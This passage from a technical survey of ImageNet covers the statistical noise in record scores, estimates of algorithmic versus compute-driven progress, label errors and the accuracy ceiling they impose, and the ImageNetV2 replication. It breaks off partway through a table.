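If the validation images are a random sample of pictures of this kind, the standard error of a 91% score is

√(0.91 × 0.09 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.25 points either way. CoCa's 91.0% and the best soup's 90.98% differ by 0.02 points, which is 10 images. Rounding makes even the order uncertain. A score of 91.0% could be anything from 90.95% to 91.05%, so CoCa may have classified about 15 fewer images correctly than the soup, or up to 35 more.

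The standard error understates how well the benchmark can separate two systems, because it describes how a single score would vary from one sample of images to another. An unusually hard sample lowers every system's score and hardly affects the difference between two of them. As with MNIST, only images that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. If there are 2,000 such images, the standard error of the difference is √2,000, or about 45 images (0.09 points), half of what it would be if each system had its own sample. By the formula used earlier for MNIST, a lead of 76 images would then be enough for 95% confidence. A lead of 10 would be enough only if there were 34 or fewer such images, which is hardly possible when each system makes about 4,500 mistakes.

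On the same assumption, CoAtNet's lead of 215 images over ViT-G was clearly real, but the best soup's lead of 50 over CoAtNet was not clearly so. BASIC-L with Lion was about 110 images ahead of CoAtNet, so the record took 20 months to rise by an amount the benchmark could reliably detect. Sampling is not the only source of noise, since training the same network again from different random weights also changes its score a little.

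### Compute, data and algorithms

To separate the causes of progress, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to published results from more than a hundred ImageNet models. Apart from random variation, it treats top-1 accuracy *P* as a product,

*P* = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C* stands for effective computation and *D* for effective data. With *t* for the number of years since 2012, and with computation and data measured relative to AlexNet's, the fitted values are

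*C* = 0.889 + 0.159*t* + 0.154 ln(computation)
*D* = 1.783 + 0.019*t* + 0.063 ln(data)

The terms in *t* represent better algorithms, which get more out of the same resources. For AlexNet, *t* and both logarithms are zero, and the formula gives 61%. Because the formula multiplies two numbers below 1, more computation can never fully make up for a shortage of data.

How much each factor contributed to the progress depends on which others had already changed. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore calculated each factor's contribution for every possible order of changes and took the average, known in game theory as the Shapley value.

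| Comparison | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a still larger transformer | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |

Over the whole period, algorithms and computation mattered about equally. Algorithms contributed most in the contest years, and after 2015 researchers relied more on larger models and more data.

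The formula also gives a rough idea of why the later records needed outside images. With unlimited computation, σ(*C*) approaches 1 and accuracy approaches σ(*D*). For the algorithms of 2022, this limit is about 88% with ImageNet's own training images and 92% with three billion images, slightly above the records of about 87% and 91%. These limits are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the constant in *D* alone would put the limit for AlexNet's data and methods between 77% and 91%.

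Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months. They assumed a constant rate because they had too few results to estimate how it changed, so the study can't show whether algorithmic progress slowed along with gains in record accuracy. They also left out networks found by architecture search, including the EfficientNets.

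In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the same thing more directly, by training newer networks until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% and counting the calculations this took. The number fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. The most efficient network in 2019, the small EfficientNet, needed about half as many calculations as AlexNet per pass through the training images, and 22 times fewer passes. At the traditional rate of improvement in computer chips, hardware efficiency would have risen about 11-fold over the same seven years.

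The factor of 44 depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet was almost at its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the factor would have been 30 if its designers had stopped there. Adjusting how fast the newer networks learned at the start often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The compute needed to reach ResNet-50's higher accuracy fell at nearly the same rate, tenfold in about four years.

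The gap between 9 and 16 months is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that a low target such as AlexNet's accuracy makes algorithms look less important, because older methods could reach it with more computation. When they repeated the threshold method, the halving time was about eight months for a target of 60% accuracy and less than one month for a target of 88%, because early methods could barely have reached 88% with any amount of computation. A single halving time is therefore a poor summary of progress at high accuracies.

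Models kept becoming more efficient after growth in record accuracy slowed. In 2020 ViT needed 632 million weights to reach 88.55%. By February 2023 a version with 86 million weights reached 88.6%. It took little compute to run, but it was trained to imitate a model with 22 billion weights, so creating it took a lot. Small networks trained only on ImageNet-1k improved as well. *CoCAViT* (2025) describes one with 27.8 million weights, about as many as ResNet-50, that scores 84.0%. That is nearly eight points more than the original ResNet-50 and close to the overall record of early 2019.

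### Fewer attempts at the record

Although the record has levelled off, top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Most papers now use it to compare designs with similar size and computational requirements. *ViT-5* (2026), for example, describes a transformer that reaches 86.0% when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, against 85.4% for comparable transformers and 85.5% for convolutional networks. This was a gain within its class of models but not an overall record, because VOLO had reached 87.1% with the same training data five years earlier.

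Attempts to get the highest possible score became rarer. OpenCodePapers lists about 90 results between 86% and 91% from 2022, 16 from 2023 and 10 from 2024, and none newer than November 2024. Part of that fall reflects poorer record-keeping. Papers With Code, which had kept the main ImageNet ranking, closed in July 2025, and many later results may never have reached a public list. But the count had already dropped by four-fifths in 2023, while the site was still running, so researchers' interest had probably shifted by then.

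Much of the effort went into models trained on both images and text, such as CoCa. These models can work with any set of class names, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of classes has to learn a new final layer for each new list. ImageNet was one of many tests Yu and colleagues ran on CoCa, which also covered video, searching for images by description and answering questions about pictures.

### Multimodal language models as classifiers

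Multimodal language models, which are general-purpose language models that also accept images, reply in free text, so researchers must decide how to ask the question and how to convert the reply into one of the 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues found that these choices can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on one validation image from each of 625 classes and scored its answers against the original labels. It scored 99.6% when choosing among the right answer and three random classes, 90.7% when the three wrong options were classes that a strong image classifier often confuses with the right one, and 74.7% when choosing from all 1,000 class names.

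The multiple-choice version is easy because random wrong options are rarely similar to the right one. Given a photo of a small brown dog, a model can pick "Norwich terrier" over "volcano", "spoon" and "bus" even if it can't distinguish a Norwich terrier from other dogs. Earlier studies disagreed on whether language models could match specialised image models, and Kisel and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to such differences in how the models were tested.

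They also compared ways of handling replies on 31,250 images from the same classes. In the strict method, the model receives the full list of class names, and any reply not on it counts as wrong. In a more lenient method, such a reply is replaced with the class name closest in meaning. In a third, the model names what is in the image without seeing a list, and its reply is matched to the closest class name.

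| Model | Full list, strict | Full list, closest name | No list | Replies not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

InternVL3.5 scores more than 20 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision under the strict method, but lower when there is no list. LLaVA-OneVision's strict score is low partly because more than a quarter of its replies were not on the list, which reflects its ability to follow instructions more than its ability to recognise objects.

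Specialised classifiers score much higher than language models on the original labels. Volkov and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the 48,114 validation images in which they had found at least one object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%, and EVA-02, a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 91.3%. A fine-tuned classifier learns how ImageNet's makers used each class name, including their mistakes, while a language model relies on the name's ordinary meaning. Correcting the labels raises GPT-5.4's score by about five points and leaves EVA-02's almost unchanged, so some of the gap comes from the labels rather than from differences in the models' ability to recognise objects.

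## Label errors in ImageNet and the accuracy they allow

Record accuracy on ImageNet has been about 91% since 2021. The remaining room for improvement could be nine points or almost none, depending on how many of the labels are right. A label error is a label for an object that isn't in the image. Estimates of the number of label errors have risen considerably since 2014, partly because researchers checked more carefully and partly because they counted different things.

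### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the contest organisers found about five wrong labels among the 1,500 test images that Karpathy had classified, or 0.3%. They found these labels while sorting the mistakes that Karpathy and GoogLeNet had made with five guesses per image. This check could easily miss a wrong label, because an answer counted as correct if any of its five guesses matched that label.

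Tsipras and colleagues had up to nine people judge each of 10,000 ImageNet validation images. In 150 images, nobody saw an object of the labelled class. In another 119, people could choose among several labels but never chose ImageNet's label for any object. Together these are 2.7% of the images.

The same year, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set and found that the original label was correct for 90% of the images they could label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, put the share of incorrect labels at about 6% based on a check by paid online workers, and about 20% based on a slower check by experts. In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 images, and put the share of incorrect labels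 at about 12%.

| Year | Study | Images people checked | Wrong labels | Images with several listed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Contest organisers | 1,500 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 2020 | Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 | 10% of images given a label | 14.9% |
| 2021 | Northcutt and colleagues, online workers | 5,440 | 5.8% | |
| 2021 | Northcutt and colleagues, experts | 1,934 | about 20% | |
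| 2026 | Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 12% | 33.3% |

### Wrong labels and incomplete labels

The 20% figure is the highest mainly because it includes labels that are correct but incomplete. Northcutt and colleagues first searched for suspicious labels with a method called confident learning. It uses the predictions of a network, ResNet-50, to estimate how often images of one class carry the label of another, then flags the images whose labels fit the predictions worst. It flagged 5,440 validation images.

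Five Mechanical Turk workers saw each flagged image with its original label and the alternative the network predicted, and could choose either, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone, which gave 2,916 errors. In 597 of these, most workers said that both labels applied, and in 598 no answer had a majority. In the remaining 1,721, or 3.4% of the validation set, most workers rejected the original label.

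The experts reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each class, and spent 67 seconds on each label where the workers had spent five. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, so the network had missed most of the errors. But in more than half of these cases both names applied. The label named nothing present in 6.9% of the unflagged images and 28.3% of the flagged ones. Since the network flagged 10.9% of the validation set, the overall share of label errors in the strict sense is

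0.891 × 6.9% + 0.109 × 28.3% ≈ 9.2%

with a margin of error of at least 1.4 points. This is much closer to the 12% of 2026 than the headline figure is.

With the same method, Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong labels among MNIST's 10,000 test images and 54 among CIFAR-10's. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they found 585, or 5.9%. These counts are minimums, because workers checked only flagged images. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 counts roughly equal the number of mistakes the best systems make, between nine and 13 on MNIST and about 50 on CIFAR-10. If the workers were right about the 15 digits, a system with nine mistakes must have matched at least six wrong labels, so a lower error rate on either benchmark would no longer indicate better recognition.

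### How Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set

The workers who first labelled ImageNet judged one class at a time. Beyer and colleagues wanted people to compare several possible labels for the same image, but 1,000 classes were too many to compare, so they used 19 image models to narrow the choice. The candidates for each image were its original label, each model's top prediction, and other classes that the models scored unusually highly.

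This gave 13 candidates per image on average, too many to check cheaply. Five experts labelled 256 images as a reference, and the team searched for a smaller group of models that still proposed almost all the experts' labels. It found a group of six that proposed 97% of those labels and averaged 7.4 candidates per image.

For about half of the images, all six models agreed with the original label, and the team kept it without human review. The other 24,889 images went to paid raters, who saw up to eight candidate labels at once. For each label, they answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. Five people rated each image. A statistical method then estimated how often each rater made mistakes and weighted the answers accordingly. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rating, because raters often couldn't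 tell species apart and the original labels drew indirectly on specialist websites.

The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team left out the remaining 3,163 images, which received no label. Beyer and colleagues call a model's score on the new labels ReaL accuracy. A prediction is correct if it matches any of the image's labels, as in the multi-label accuracy of Shankar and colleagues.

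### Gains that carried over only in part

| System | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| FixResNeXt | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

Beyer and colleagues sorted their models by accuracy on the original labels and fitted a straight line to each half. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones in the less accurate half, but only 0.51 in the more accurate half. The difference between the slopes is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

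Scores on the new labels are higher and have less room to rise, so some decline in the slope is expected. The slope also declines on the log-odds scale, which allows for this. On that scale, the gain on the new labels was 1.17 times the gain on the old ones from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and 0.78 times from ResNet-50 to Noisy Student. After ResNet-50, accuracy on the better labels therefore kept rising, but more slowly than the original scores suggested.

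The comparison between the top models is less reliable. Noisy Student beat BiT-L, a large Google model pretrained on photographs from outside ImageNet, by 0.8 points on the original labels and by 0.01 on the new ones. BiT-L was one of the six models used to generate candidate labels, so raters could approve every unusual answer it gave. Noisy Student was not one of the six, so raters may never have seen some of its correct answers.

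Predictions from Noisy Student and BiT-L both matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. Beyer and colleagues also looked at images where a model disagreed with the original label and only one of the two matched the new labels. For early models, the match was usually the original label, but for recent models it was usually the model's prediction. A benchmark is of limited use for comparing models that are correct more often than its labels.

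### The desktop computer example

Models can also gain accuracy by learning which of several correct answers ImageNet's makers happened to record. To measure this, Beyer and colleagues calculated how well a fair guesser would do, one that knows everything in the picture and names one of the listed classes at random. If a class has *n* images and image *i* has *k*ᵢ correct labels, the guesser's expected accuracy on the class is

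(1/*n*) × Σᵢ 1/*k*ᵢ

Photographs labelled "desktop computer" nearly always show other objects from ImageNet's list of classes, including a monitor in 87% of them and a keyboard in 78%. The fair guesser would match the original label on 29.9% of these photographs, while Noisy Student matched it on 71.1%.

To score the extra 41 points, the model must have learned some difference, beyond the objects they show, between pictures found by searching for desktop computers and pictures found by searching for monitors. Older networks had learned it too, since VGG-16, from 2014, scored 60%. On other classes only the newer models beat the guesser. For cucumbers, which often appear beside courgettes, the guesser scores 74%, VGG-16 71% and Noisy Student 93%.

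Tsipras and colleagues asked people to choose the main object in 2,156 images with several listed objects, and in 650 of them a majority chose something other than the labelled object. Models still predicted the original label for these 650 images far more often than a random choice among the objects would. Naming the main object can also beat a random choice, since a photograph taken to show a desktop computer probably has the computer in the middle, but that doesn't explain the result for images where people chose a different object. For example, people looking at a soldier in a spiked helmet tend to answer "military uniform", while the label and the models' prediction are both "pickelhaube", the name of the helmet. A model can learn that ImageNet pictures with both objects usually carry the helmet's label, but this would be of little use outside ImageNet.

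Faulty labels also affect training. Beyer and colleagues removed about a tenth of the training images because their labels did not match BiT-L's predictions. They also trained the network to score each class separately, so that it could accept several at once. With both changes, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for 900 passes through the data rose from 75.9% to 78.5% on the original labels and from 81.6% to 84.1% on the new ones.

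### Classes without a clear meaning

Relabelling requires people to know what each class means, but *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared the earlier relabelling studies and found that people often did not. More than one study had examined 57% of the validation images. The studies gave identical labels to only 33% of all validation images, so they disagreed on about two in five of the images they shared.

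Many of the disagreements come from the class list. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, which hardly differs from a tabby, another class. In everyday English the name also covers small wild cats of Central and South America. The images in the class include all of these and many tigers, which have their own class. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for lighting fires with the sun's rays, but ImageNet's makers filled the class with pictures of sunglasses, which also have a separate class. Kisel and colleagues listed 151 classes that overlap with others, are parts of others, or nearly always appear beside them.

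The images in some classes also differ between the training and validation sets, which the organisers collected up to three years apart. The training images for "canoe" are mostly canoes, but all 50 validation images show kayaks, which have no class of their own. A model that matches images with text scored 48% on this class under the name "canoe" and 100% when Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak". All 50 validation images therefore count as label errors if the class keeps its name, but none do if it is renamed "kayak".

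Other classes need a specialist. Kisel and colleagues had an expert examine four classes from the weasel family, with these results:

| Class | Validation labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Mink | 68% |
| Weasel | 44% |
| Polecat | 32% |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% |

Only one of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed a black-footed ferret, and 80% showed domestic ferrets. Paid workers had missed many of these errors in earlier checks. Asking more workers would not have helped, because people who don't know the species tend to make the same mistake.

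The organisers had also removed duplicate pictures within each class but not between classes. As a result, 797 validation images are exact copies of training images with a different label, as *When does dough become a bagel?* found in 2022. The validation set also contains 29 pairs of identical images with different labels. A classifier that gives the same answer for the same picture must get at least one image in each pair wrong. When Kisel and colleagues removed all the exact duplicates, the accuracy of one ImageNet-trained network rose from 85.6% to 86.6%.

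### ReImageNet

For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators instead of hiring online workers. They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, such as terriers, so that nobody had to keep the whole list in mind. Before labelling, an annotator looked through the images in each class and wrote a working definition based on them. If the class name didn't fit the images, the team usually changed the name. "Ear", for instance, officially means the seed head of any cereal, but nearly all the images show maize. Under strict dictionary definitions, the share of labels counted as wrong would have been higher than 12%.

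The annotators then drew a box around each object and named it, with the help of suggestions from several models. Some labels required research. The label "Saharan horned viper" on one photograph looked right to a non-expert, but an image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake was a sidewinder, an American species.

At first the annotators labelled every object they could find. The result then depended on how hard each of them looked, since a sock a few dozen pixels high, for example, is recognisable only from the foot it is on. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that a person notices straight away. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high share of multi-label images, 33.3%, to the thoroughness of the first approach. That share therefore depends partly on the instructions, as does the 15% to 22% in earlier studies.

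The 12% consists of 4,150 images in which a listed class is present but the label names a different one, and 1,886 images (3.8% of all the images) that show no listed class.

ReImageNet is the most complete set of labels so far, but some of its corrections will be wrong. Its annotators were not specialists in animals, and model suggestions may have influenced them. Volkov and colleagues published the labels while a second round of checks, with suggestions from multimodal language models, was still under way, though they expected it to change little.

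### Mistakes that remain after expert review

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Google researchers examined how many of a good model's apparent mistakes were real. The model was a vision transformer with three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They tested it on the part of the validation set for which Shankar and colleagues had recorded all correct classes. By those labels, it was right on 96.3% of the images and made 676 mistakes.

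Five of the researchers reviewed all 676. They looked up unfamiliar classes, compared each picture with others of its class, and discussed every case on which they disagreed. In one case, the model had classified a yellow car as a taxi. The researchers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found that the model was right.

In 298 cases the panel found no clear mistake, because the prediction was acceptable, the picture was unclear or the label was faulty. Of the 378 real mistakes, 40.7% were major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who knew the classes. In one, the model classified pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The rest were subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog. Major mistakes affected less than 1% of the images, but they show that the model had not fully learned the task.

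A more accurate model, one of the soups that held the record in 2022, made 249 real mistakes, 36% of them major. It scored 98.6% with the panel's corrections, against 97.4% for the best person Shankar and colleagues had tested. On objects alone, that person scored slightly higher, 99.0% to the soup's 98.8%.

These scores near 98% are hard to reconcile with ReImageNet, on which the best model tested scores 91.4%. Part of the difference arises because the panel reviewed only images for which a model's prediction differed from the accepted labels. If a model had learned to reproduce a wrong label, its answer counted as correct and nobody reviewed it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Beyer and colleagues likewise kept the original label without review wherever six models all predicted it, so their method can miss the same kind of error.

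### The highest accuracy the original labels allow

ReImageNet makes it possible to calculate ImageNet's ceiling, the highest score for a system that always names an object truly present. Of the 50,000 validation images, 48,114 show at least one listed class. In 4,150 of these the original label names something that isn't there, and a truthful system would never match it. The ceiling on these images is therefore

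(48,114 − 4,150) / 48,114 = 43,964 / 48,114 ≈ 91.4%

EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, matches the original label on 91.33% of the same images, about 20 images short of the ceiling. Being this close to the ceiling does not mean that the model recognises nearly everything. The next table uses its accuracy on the new labels, with approximate counts calculated from rounded percentages.

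| | Images | EVA-02 names a present object | EVA-02 names nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label right | 43,964 | 42,570 | 1,390 |
| Original label wrong | 4,150 | 1,400 | 2,750 |
| Total | 48,114 | 43,970 | 4,150 |

EVA-02 matches about 43,940 of the original labels. At most 42,570 of those matches can be on correctly labelled images, so at least 1,370 must be matches to wrong labels, about a third of all the wrong labels in the set. These nearly offset the 1,390 correct labels it misses, which is why its total is so close to the ceiling. It still misclassifies about one image in twelve when scored against the new labels.

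The ceiling would be hard to reach even for a system with perfect vision if it hadn't been trained on ImageNet's labels, because it would have to name the same object as the original label in every multi-label image. A system that picked one of the correct classes at random would match only about 72% of the original labels, based on the number of classes ReImageNet records per image. On multi-label images whose original label is correct, random picks would match about 39%, while EVA-02 matches between 88% and 97%. EVA-02's higher rate comes partly from naming the most prominent object, as a person would, and partly from patterns learned from the training labels, like the one with desktop computers.

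Published record accuracies are measured on all 50,000 images, including 1,886 that fit none of the listed classes. No answer is correct for these images, but a system can still match the label by choosing the closest class, such as "polecat" for a domestic ferret. EVA-02 matches about three-quarters of these labels. A system that gave only correct answers for the other images could score at most 87.9% if it matched none of these labels, and 91.7% if it matched all of them. The record scores of 91.0% and 91.1% are near the top of this range. The outlying score of 92.4% is above it, so if that score is right, the model must have repeated at least 350 wrong labels.

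The exact maximum accuracy depends on whose label corrections one accepts. Volkov and colleagues sorted the images in the earlier relabelling studies by whether the new labels include the original one. Their counts give the following limits.

| New labels from | Images with a listed class | Original label wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 1,484 | 84.7% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 46,837 | 4,531 | 90.3% |
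| Volkov and colleagues | 48,114 | 4,150 | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 457 | 97.7% |

The lowest figure is too low. Tsipras and colleagues' annotators had no special training and had to choose one name per object, so they often picked the wrong breed or species. Their choice differed from the original label in 1,327 single-object images. EVA-02 agreed with the annotators on only 16% of these images, but with ReImageNet's labels on 77%. The highest figure is harder to dismiss, because Shankar and colleagues judged the models' predictions themselves instead of relying on paid workers. If they were right about the labels, the best models can still improve by several points. But their labels and ReImageNet's differ a good deal on the same images, and EVA-02 scores 96.3% by their labels and 91.2% by ReImageNet's. The two studies that relabelled the entire validation set produced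 figures within about a point of each other.

### Whether noisy labels can still rank systems

A benchmark with wrong labels may misstate how accurate systems are but still rank them correctly. Moritz Hardt's research group argues that this is usually the case. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of the group's work, states that noisy labels are "not a problem for reliable benchmarking".

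The argument is simplest with two classes. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, at random, and that a system's true accuracy is *a*. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, label errors shrink the gaps in measured accuracy between systems but don't change the systems' order. With 10% of labels wrong, a true lead of two points is measured as 1.6.

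Dorner and Hardt (2024) go further in *Don't Label Twice*, proving that the best way to find the better of two such classifiers on a fixed budget is to buy one label each for many images rather than several labels each for fewer. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 labels and each is wrong 10% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels per image would cut the error rate to 2.8% but leave only 1,000 images. How clearly the better classifier stands out is roughly proportional to (1 − 2*e*) × √(number of images), where *e* is the label error rate. This comes to 44 with single labels and 30 with majority votes.

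Hardt's group also has evidence from an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset it built with as many classes and images as ImageNet but with labels from a noisy web crawl. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that six well-known learning methods, trained from scratch on ImageNot, showed gains similar to those on ImageNet. The group says the methods ranked in the same order on both datasets.

The relabelling studies mostly support this view. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels, and the ranking hardly changed. Beyer and colleagues list 29 models. Of the 406 possible pairs, only two change order on the new labels, and in both the original gap was less than half a percentage point. So for the large gains of the contest years, wrong labels did not affect which methods ranked higher.

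But the formula assumes that every system is equally likely to agree with a wrong label, and on ImageNet this is not so. Among images with a wrong label, let *r* be the share on which a system repeats it, and let *a* now be its accuracy on the correctly labelled images. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *er*

If 8.6% of the labels are wrong (*e* = 8.6%), as in ReImageNet, a system that repeats 10 percentage points more of the wrong labels than another gains almost 0.9 percentage points in accuracy, which is several times the gap between the 2021 and 2023 records.

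Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a correction. The model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. These results probably exaggerate the effect of correcting the labels, because workers could choose only the correction that ResNet-50 had proposed. This favoured ResNet-50, which came second, and perhaps the closely related ResNet-18.

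Volkov and colleagues' results show a smaller effect without that bias. Of the 45 possible pairs among their ten models, four change order when the models are scored on the new labels. In all four, the model that falls behind relied on ImageNet's training labels, while the one that moves ahead had learned to match pictures with text. The largest lead to be reversed was 1.6 points, well beyond sampling error.

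The original labels therefore rank systems well if the systems were trained on those labels and their scores differ by more than about half a point. Since 2021, the leading systems' scores have mostly been closer than that, and many newer models never trained on ImageNet's labels.

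## New test images: ImageNetV2 and the harder test sets

Recht and colleagues wanted to know how much of the rise in accuracy came from adaptive overfitting to the validation images, which correcting the labels does not show. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could.

### How the new test sets were made

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search word, because the mix of words within a class affects how hard it is to classify. The most common word for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". They kept the 25 most common words for each class, which cover about 95% of CIFAR-10. One researcher picked about 9,000 unused images by following the original instructions,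 and a second removed any that were unclear or broke the rules. They then drew about 2,000 images in the same proportions of search words as CIFAR-10 and removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images.

The researchers modelled ImageNetV2 on ImageNet's validation set, which comes almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for each class among photographs from the year after July 2012, when ImageNet's own collection had ended, and added a second year for classes with too few pictures. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might have relied on a network trained on ImageNet, which would have favoured pictures that such networks already recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

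Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 48 pictures at a time and marked those that showed a given class. At least ten people judged each picture, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. Each set of 48 included some original validation images, so the same workers rated both original and new pictures. Recht and colleagues then chose ten new pictures per class with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. If half the original pictures of a class had a selection frequency above 0.8, so did about five of the ten new ones. After a final check for wrong labels, they had the 10,000 images now known as ImageNetV2.

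### Lower scores in almost the same order

Every system tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | System | Original images | New images | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
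| CIFAR-10 | Random, untrained filters | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | 152-layer ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The best ImageNet network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on the new test images. The lower figure is close to the winning score of 2013, so Recht and colleagues compare the drop to about five years of progress.

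The order of the systems hardly changed, however, and a system's old score predicted its new one very well. In per cent, the best-fitting lines are

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope of accuracy on the new images against accuracy on the old ones has a 95% interval of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones, so better systems tended to lose less accuracy on the new images.

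### Why this counts against adaptive overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the fall in a system's score into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − *A*) + (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − new score)

Here *A* is the system's true accuracy on all images of the old kind, and *B* is its true accuracy on all images of the new kind. The first part of the fall comes from adaptive overfitting, plus a little chance. The second comes from distribution shift, meaning a difference in kind between the old and new images, and the third comes from chance. With 10,000 new images, chance moves a score by about one point at most, so the first two parts must make up nearly all of the fall.

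Nobody can tell the first two explanations apart from a single system's results. But later systems had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images than earlier ones, so overfitting should have caused a larger drop in their accuracy on the new images. In an extreme case, accuracy on new images would have stopped rising while the published scores kept going up. Recht and colleagues found nothing like this. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones.

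The slope is weaker evidence than the preserved order because it depends on the scale used for accuracy. A harder test moves scores towards the middle of the range, where the same improvement in skill raises accuracy more. On the log-odds scale, the rise from AlexNet to PNASNet is 1.32 on the old images and 1.20 on the new ones, so the slope is slightly below 1. Even if overfitting caused all of that difference, it would explain only about a tenth of the progress on the old images.

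This check could miss overfitting that inflated every system's score by the same amount, because the order and the slope would be unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that ruling it out would probably require new images from exactly the same source as the old ones. The lost MNIST digits that Yadav and Bottou rebuilt come close to meeting that requirement, and error on them rose only slightly.

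Several other explanations for the drop also failed. Retuning one CIFAR-10 network's settings raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to only 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to its training set barely improved its score on the other half. About 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test images were near-copies of training images, but this could explain at most one percentage point of the drop. Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

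People did not find the new images harder either. Nine graduate students labelled the images that systems most often got wrong in the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets, and on average scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones. The five trained people whom Shankar and colleagues tested scored within a point of their original ImageNet accuracy when they labelled ImageNetV2.

### A bias in matching the images

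Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how workers filtered the images made the new test harder. To check, they built two more test sets from the same candidate pictures from Flickr.

| Choice of images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
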